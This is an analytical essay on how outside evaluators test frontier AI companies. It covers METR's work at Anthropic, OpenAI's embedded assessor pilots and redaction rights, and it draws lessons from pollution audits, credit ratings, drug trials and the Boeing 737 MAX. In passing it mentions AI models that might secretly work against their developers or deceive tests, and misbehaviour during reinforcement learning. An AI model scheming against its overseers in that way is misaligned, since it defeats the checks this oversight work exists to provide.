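METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, is the best available test of how such terms work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

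METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI created to track models' abilities. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Although METR is an outside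 evaluator, its analysis still relied partly on a measure that Anthropic had adapted.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

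Despite the redactions, METR wrote in its separate review of Anthropic's risk report that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Because this conclusion was unwelcome to Anthropic, it is good evidence that METR kept control of its findings.

Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read that evidence differently, in either direction. METR's summary is therefore a weaker substitute for the hidden evidence than it would have been if that evidence had all pointed clearly one way.

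### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with four organisations. Apollo, METR and the AI testing nonprofit Transluce are evaluators, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The terms below come from the announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from posts by Apollo and Transluce.

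| Organisation | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
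| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

These projects let outsiders examine much more than a finished model. METR can design its own searches and experiments, although OpenAI has agreed to only one training run for this first phase. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests, which few outsiders have been able to do. A review of a test's design could reveal, for example, that a company's test for deception is too easy, even if every reported score is correct.

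The terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

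OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep its promise. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He thinks the pilots plausibly meet the accord but worries that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge.

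NPR reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for the second rule, since an employee's offhand remark may be wrong. The first rule is more worrying, because an employee who believes that managers ignored a bad test result is unlikely to tell Apollo if Apollo then has to tell the managers. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but that doesn't help if they don't know whom to ask for.

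The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious limit. Apollo argues for embedded evaluation on the grounds that a model can do harm inside a company long before release. The most useful findings may therefore concern models the public has never heard of. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public might never learn that action had been needed.

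Goodfire's role is different again, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. Goodfire's knowledge may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company helping to fix a training run is poorly placed to judge the result.

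### Why companies want secrecy

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers can use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its architecture, and that notes on a safety filter's weak points would help anyone trying to get past it. Evaluators could also misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Even a careful evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

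METR's study shows how hard it can be to separate trade secrets from evidence of risk. To judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had to learn how Anthropic was using it, which competitors would also like to know. If publishing the full evidence helped other companies speed up too, it would increase the risk METR set out to measure.

Secrecy can also protect a company from bad publicity. Reuters notes that the talks took place while AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings, when a damaging report could be especially costly. A company could hide an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret, and few outsiders would know enough to object. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI did this. But a company could use the same redaction right to remove either a real trade secret or an embarrassing fact, and its explanation alone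 isn't enough to show which it removed.

Some precautions do little harm to an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of which files an evaluator opens, and software that lets evaluators study a model closely without the model leaving the company's servers. Each company could also appoint someone to handle evaluators' requests, so that researchers lose less time.

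Two of the measures that Reuters describes would have greater drawbacks. Having company staff watch embedded evaluators might stop leaks, but it might also make employees less willing to speak openly. Companies also discussed preventing evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Capable evaluators are scarce, so this could leave some companies with inexperienced ones. It would also make companies harder to compare, whereas an evaluator that sees several can notice when one is unusually careless. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and OpenAI named it as an assessor 18 days later, which a long waiting period would have prevented.

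### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to let evaluators disclose what they could not see or publish. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. These arrangements are much better than a contract whose terms are secret.

How much readers learn from such a notice depends on what the company usually redacts. In a hypothetical case, readers think there is a 30% chance that a missing passage contains bad news. If the company removes 80% of bad news and only 20% of harmless material, the removal should raise their estimate to about 63%. If it removes 80% of everything, the estimate should stay at 30%. A company can therefore make redaction notices almost useless by redacting routinely. Readers also learn more when the notice explains why each passage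 is missing and which conclusion it supported, as METR tried to do in its table. A count of deleted words alone would be of little use, since one deleted figure may matter more than ten deleted pages.

Someone other than the company could also check whether the cuts are justified. METR (2025) did this in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, and METR judged the cuts justified on balance. That was easier than the 2026 case because most of Anthropic's argument rested on information it was publishing anyway. METR was also reviewing someone else's report, and an evaluator can hardly arbitrate a dispute over its own.

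Under the Transluce agreement, disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, so it can bypass a manager who is protecting a launch date, but the committee is still part of the foundation's board. A more neutral arbiter would need to see the full text, understand what competitors could learn from it, and have no stake in either side. It would also have to decide within days, because a ruling after the next model has launched would be of little use. Both sides would need to agree in advance to follow its rulings, or the company could ignore any it disliked.

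Evaluators should also be free to report that they don't have enough evidence. If they can only report "we found a danger" or "we found no danger", the company benefits from withholding access, because an evaluator who sees less finds less. That benefit disappears if evaluators can also report "we cannot tell" and the company has to treat that result as a reason for caution. METR (2026) gave a verdict of this kind in its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, which suggests that such a finding can be useful without proof of danger.

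This freedom could be abused as well. No evaluation is complete, so an evaluator that dislikes a company could always ask for one more test. Evaluators and companies could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would be enough, much as the UK AI Security Institute drafts the claims it expects to make before testing a model. If the company later refused to provide some of that evidence, the evaluator could point to the agreement.

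The last proposal is a safe harbour, a promise in a contract or a law that people who test AI systems in good faith will not face legal action for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes one that covers work within an agreed scope and process. This would help a small nonprofit that could not afford to defend a lawsuit, even one it would win. But the company often sets the scope and process, so an evaluator who found something serious outside them might be unprotected.

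Researchers who test a model without the company's invitation need a different kind of protection. Asking the public version for dangerous answers may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account. A safe harbour could prevent this as long as the researcher respected users' privacy, reported serious flaws to the company first and waited a fixed time before publishing. It would have to exclude anyone who published working instructions for a weapon, since a claim of good faith does not make those harmless. Employees who speak to evaluators would also need protection from dismissal, which can deter them as much as a lawsuit would.

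This legal protection would not require a company to give evaluators access, and a company that disliked a report could still choose another evaluator next time.

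## What do other industries show about inspectors paid by those they inspect?

Companies outside AI can often drop an inspector too. Credit rating agencies, accountants and pollution auditors have spent decades working for the organisations they judge, and researchers have measured how this affects their reports. The results are relevant to AI because several proposed American laws would let developers choose and pay their own licensed verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

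### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to get an outside audit every year, because government inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and sent the results to the state regulator.

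The court had foreseen a conflict of interest, so an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing a false report. These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

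Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial they ran with the regulator on 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half the factories under new rules. Under these rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central pool paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers did unannounced back-checks, repeating a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

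The researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old rules to test the accuracy of the ordinary reports. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' soot and dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by roughly 80%, though a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

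Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules changed their incentives. Better auditors therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly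 over.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules produced the results, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it, and back-checks would do little if factories could still seek out lenient auditors. There is some weaker evidence on individual rules. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when it began paying auditors for accuracy, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after back-checks of their work there. Neither finding isolates the effect of random assignment or pooled payment, which are both common in proposals for AI.

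The trial also did not change the design of the test. The authorities had already decided which pollutants to measure and what the limits were, and the auditors and engineers used the same standard procedures. The trial's findings therefore apply most directly to running an AI test and reporting the score, and less directly to deciding what to measure, which an AI evaluator would have to do even with perfect incentives.

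Back-checks would work for some parts of an AI evaluation. A second team could rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, which might be easier than measuring smoke that changes from day to day. But if both teams used the same weak prompts, they would get the same low score, and paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with each other.

Random assignment would also work less well in AI. In the trial's second year, 27 audit firms worked under the new system, so a factory could not easily predict its next auditor. If only three evaluators could test a certain risk, each company would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same one again, so an evaluator might still gain from being on good terms with the company.

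In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited a factory. The researchers had tentatively estimated that the trial's new rules cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the back-checks began colluding with the auditors.

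### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors once paid rating agencies for their ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. This arrangement is called issuer-pays.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, roughly equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. The rise lowered the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

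Comparing the same bonds rules out many other explanations, such as an improving economy, which would have affected both agencies. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. The conflict of interest was greater for these bonds because S&P had more to earn or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

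However, a higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. It attributes this to the private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. S&P might therefore have been too strict before 1974 because it knew too little. That doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only on some bonds, although the issuers with the most to gain may also have shared the most information. Both studies find that ratings rose, but they disagree about whether the rise made them worse.

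AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, since a closer relationship with a company can give them better evidence. But they don't necessarily need the company's money to get that evidence, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. A bond rating agency in 1974 may have had no comparable way to get private information without becoming a contractor.

The securities behind the 2008 financial crisis are a closer comparison with AI than ordinary bonds are, because they combined many loans into complex products and the rating agencies had little experience of how these would behave in a crash. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's monitoring team judged such products more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that commercial pressure can distort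 ratings even when someone in the same organisation has a more accurate view. An AI evaluator could therefore ask a team that never deals with the client to review its conclusions.

Payment by issuers can't fully explain the rating failures before 2008, because Moody's had by then been charging issuers for more than thirty years. Its employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that the culture changed after Moody's became a listed company, and that managers put revenue and market share first. Two evaluators that charge the same fees may therefore behave differently if one is under more pressure to grow.

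Rating agencies also need investors to trust them, which gives them a reason to be accurate. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old rules. They suggest that reputation should matter more when a few large firms dominate a market, but note that it hasn't always been enough in the United States. Reputation would probably be an even weaker check on evaluations for rare AI disasters, because a wrongly rated bond may default within a few years, while an evaluator could pass dangerous models for much longer before one caused a catastrophe.

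### Financial audit before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Listed companies also pay the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits, and Andersen lost most of its clients and stopped auditing. A ruined reputation can destroy an audit firm, but that threat did not prevent Andersen's bad audits.

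The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited. It required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, which managers had often done before, and required the partner in charge to change every five years. It also created a nonprofit oversight board that inspects audit firms and can punish them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted Congress to make companies change their audit firm regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but the Act did not require this, and companies still pay their auditors.

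Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting adjustments to manipulate their profits until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, and did so less afterwards. But after the Act, companies manipulated profits more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which auditors have much less power to object to. The Enron scandal and the Act came so close together that comparing profits before and after the Act can't fully separate their effects.

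In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory disclosure can lead firms to test less. Stricter rules on reporting AI test results could similarly lead companies to choose easier tests.

Other evidence suggests that auditors resisted the conflict before the Act. In a 2002 study of auditor independence, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. Such a warning is much easier to judge in hindsight than an AI evaluator's decision to stop after fifty prompts would be, because the client either survives or doesn't.

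The new oversight reduced the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Act. Those that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed, so the average quality probably rose. AI has too few capable evaluators to lose many, and heavy paperwork might drive out small specialist groups before the careless ones.

Accountants also have detailed standards for valuing a debt or recording a sale, so an oversight inspector can compare an audit with a known procedure. AI evaluators lack standards this detailed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends a similar oversight board for AI, points out that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and its software change. A yearly audit, as in accounting, would be too infrequent for many AI risks.

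### Drug trials and the choice of comparison

Medicine is a better guide than accounting to conflicts of interest in test design, because drug companies often pay for and help design the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

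Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

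The sponsored studies randomly assigned patients and followed them up about as well as the others did, and more of them properly kept participants or researchers from knowing who was getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard quality checks miss whatever causes the bias.

One likely cause is the choice of comparison, since a new drug will look better against a poor alternative, or against a good one at too low a dose, even in an otherwise excellent trial. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, named unsuitable comparisons and selective publication of results as explanations. None of the 13 studies it found on research methods judged industry's methods to be worse. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the senior researcher on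 the 2017 review, and her colleagues also listed the framing of the question as one of the ways a sponsor can influence a trial.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that industry funded jointly with others. There might be a partly innocent explanation, which is that companies pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

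*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. The measured characteristics of the trials did not explain the gap, but selective publication of results was an important factor. In one example reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, and in one of three trials with other funding. With only three such trials, chance alone could produce a gap this large about one time in eight, so Oostrom's wider comparison is much stronger evidence than this example.

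AI companies make the same kind of choice, as Reflection did when it chose to compare its Beam model with Kimi K3. Someone who checked only the scoring would have had no reason to question that choice. In medicine, researchers can detect a bias across thousands of trials even if each trial looks sound. AI has only a few companies and few trials, which are expensive, so a bias of the same size could go unnoticed.

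The incentives also differ. A drug company usually wants to find that its product has an effect, while an AI company may prefer to find that its model gives no dangerous help, a result that small or weak trials tend to produce anyway. Studies of drug side effects are a better parallel, but the medical evidence on sponsorship is weakest there. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers comparing how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on harms. Their results were consistent with sponsored studies doing so anywhere from about a third less often to nearly three times as often.

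Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may reduce the bias. If AI companies had to register their dangerous-capability tests before running them, outsiders could see which results were never published. Experts could also object to a poor comparison before the company had a result to defend, though registration would not itself improve the comparison.

Industry-funded studies do not always report more favourable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal tests of statins, a group of heart drugs. Studies without industry money reported larger benefits, although industry-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that favoured the drug. A company may want accurate results at this early stage, since misleadingly good ones would lead it to waste money on human trials. AI companies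 likewise have good reason to test carefully when the result guides their own research. The pressure to get a favourable result is greater when they publish it to show that a finished model is safe.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An arrangement in aviation is even closer to a company designing its own test. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work. Since 2009, a group of Boeing employees has approved designs on the FAA's behalf.

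When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. Boeing had tested how pilots would cope in a simulator that reproduced the aircraft's movement but not the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. On the flights that crashed, that failure also shook the pilot's control column and set off several warnings, so the simulation had left out much of what made it difficult for pilots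 to respond as Boeing assumed.

The test could therefore give a reassuring result even if everyone ran and reported it honestly. An AI company could make a similar mistake by testing whether staff can stop a misbehaving model after one clear warning, if a real failure would produce dozens of confusing ones.

Boeing also withheld information from the FAA. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and it later made the software about four times as powerful at low speeds. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about how widely MCAS could operate.

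The investigators also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents who did the FAA's work said they had felt undue pressure. Staff at an AI company could face the same pressure if a government let them certify a model on its behalf.

Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react quickly. A government engineer who followed that guidance might have accepted the same test. The congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. Flying had also become much safer over the decades in which manufacturers did a great deal of delegated work. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who does it, and introduced fines for managers who interfere.

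Aircraft manufacturing and AI development are both dominated by a few companies that keep their designs secret and know more about their products than the government does. But investigators could recover the flight recorders and connect the two crashes within months. If an AI model had helped someone make a biological weapon, there might be no comparable record, and a single failure could kill far more people before anyone corrected the test.

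### When governments do the testing themselves

In some industries, governments don't rely solely on inspectors paid by the companies they inspect. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including how uncertain its risks are, how much it could harm outsiders, how costly its claims are to check and how sensitive its information is. They also estimated how many public employees work on the audits.

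| Industry | Average rating | Public auditing staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 |
| Aviation | 2.4 | 1,800 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 1,200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Fewer than 30 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Fewer than 30 |

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were serious and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products and the tests were standard. With radio devices, for example, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

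Stein and colleagues gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.9 because they were unsure how dangerous it would be and how many companies would build it. Those ratings date from 2024, and a reader who thinks the risks have since become clearer could narrow the range.

The researchers acknowledge that they describe who does the testing in each industry and did not measure whether it works. Nine cases also could not establish cause and effect, since scandals, politics and the skills of particular departments helped shape these systems. Some of the scores are debatable. Financial securities score only 1.5, although inaccurate ratings of these products contributed to the 2008 global financial crisis. A low score may partly reflect what people believed about an industry when they designed its oversight.

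The study offers less support for governments designing tests alone. In nuclear cybersecurity, where public control is among the strongest, all the parties help to develop the audit. Public bodies and the companies collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. Stein and colleagues expect several kinds of organisation to help develop AI audits too. Aviation also scores high for public involvement, yet Boeing employees made assumptions that determined what the test of the 737 MAX could find.

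As industries such as aviation and healthcare matured, public bodies learned from their continuing access to companies' information and wrote more standard guidelines, which later allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. Stein and colleagues consider auditors chosen by the company suitable only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. Few tests for dangerous AI capabilities meet those conditions yet.

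Public inspectors can fail even when no company pays them. Gujarat's court created the private audits because government inspections weren't working. In a second experiment with the same regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections for a random group of factories, which then obeyed the rules only slightly more often (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). According to J-PAL, 481 of the 960 factories in the sample got the extra inspections.

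The researchers had required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random, so many went to factories that weren't polluting much. When officials chose, they might visit the factories they expected to pollute most ten times a year and half of all factories less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the officials had poor information about how much each factory polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

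Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 factories, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a government could plausibly test every important model. It would still have to decide which of many possible dangers to look for in each.

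## What is the argument for governments developing more of the evaluations?

A government could test every important AI model and still learn little if the tests were bad. In a January 2025 memo, Thurnherr and colleagues argue that public bodies should design more of the tests when the possible harm is grave, because companies and many outside evaluators have reasons to prefer a reassuring result. The memo's 15 authors do not necessarily agree with every point in it.

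The argument can be written as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The more important it is to prevent a harm, the more important it is that the test designer wants to find the hazard.
2. AI companies have other interests, and so do third-party evaluators that depend on those companies for work.
3. Outsiders would struggle to detect a poor test in time. (Unstated)
4. A publicly accountable body has interests closer to the public's. (Implied)
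5. A public body can build a good test in time. (Unstated)
6. Public bodies should therefore do more of the test design where the harm is grave and the other candidates have competing interests.

The argument depends on the unstated premises that poor tests are hard to spot and that a public body can build a good test in time. If poor tests were easy to spot, a government could let companies write the tests and reject the bad ones. If a public body couldn't build a good test in time, giving it the job would replace a biased test with a useless one or none at all.

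### Does the designer's motive matter more when the harm is larger?

In the invented example of a company choosing between a lax and a rigorous test, the rigorous test was worth about $110 million to society and cost the company $3.8 million. The gap of $114 million is the expected harm to other people that the better test would prevent:

Dp(1 − s)L,

where D is the rigorous test's extra chance of detecting the hazard, p is the chance that the hazard exists, s is the company's share of the harm and L is the total harm. If the total harm were $100 million instead of $10 billion, the gap would shrink to $1.14 million. If the company bore all the harm itself, there would be no gap, however large the harm.

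The first premise is therefore sound if "important" refers to harm that falls on outsiders. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the likelihood and scale of the risk externality. As a rough guide to which harms matter most, they point to the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death. That definition seems too broad, since a chatbot's bad medical advice could meet it by causing one death.

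Every AI company has competing interests when it develops evaluations, but third parties have them to different degrees. METR needs access from the companies it tests but takes no fees from them, while Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic. The argument for governments developing more of the evaluations applies only where both companies and third parties have competing interests. An evaluator with secure funding and a legal right to see the models would weaken that argument, and a government could help create one.

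### Would outsiders notice a poor test?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability. A low score can therefore result from a weak test as well as from a safe model.

A long record of results may not help much either. Suppose that 2% of models have a serious hazard, that a rigorous test detects it 80% of the time and a lax test 20% of the time, and that neither gives false alarms. The chance of no flags in 50 models is about 45% with the rigorous test and about 82% with the lax one. An outsider would therefore learn very little from 50 clean results about which test the company was using.

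No one can check the tests against past catastrophes, either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the same difficulty for models that estimate AI risks. The disasters these models are meant to predict have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented.

Outsiders can learn more by examining how someone built the test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify assumptions that evaluations rest on, including that the designers considered all the important threats, that the stand-in tasks resemble the real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. They think many such assumptions cannot yet be well justified, and want regulators to make developers state and defend them. A reviewer could then object to a bioweapon test that considered only lone novices,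 without rerunning it. Bommasani and colleagues support a similar approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, concluding from the history of consumer products and energy that policy can build on industry's expertise if someone independent verifies its claims.

So the third premise holds for some tests but not others. A virologist can tell from reading a set of exam questions that they are too easy. It is much harder to tell from a report whether a team stopped prompting the model too soon, and an outsider may need weeks of access to find out.

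### What public accountability consists of

A public body is accountable if people outside it can find out what it did, demand reasons and make it change. Legislatures can question officials, cut budgets and rewrite the law. Courts can order an agency to follow the law or release documents. Auditors can examine its work from the inside, and everyone else can judge it by its published results.

How much of this applies to AI testing depends on the rules a testing body works under. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a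 model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A senator objected in a letter of 30 June and asked the White House to allow publication, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). One senator's letter can only put pressure on officials, but Congress could require publication by law.

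The courts have had some effect. In August the White House declined to publish the evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but Marcus wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A suit like this can make documents public, but it doesn't require a judge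 to decide whether the test is any good.

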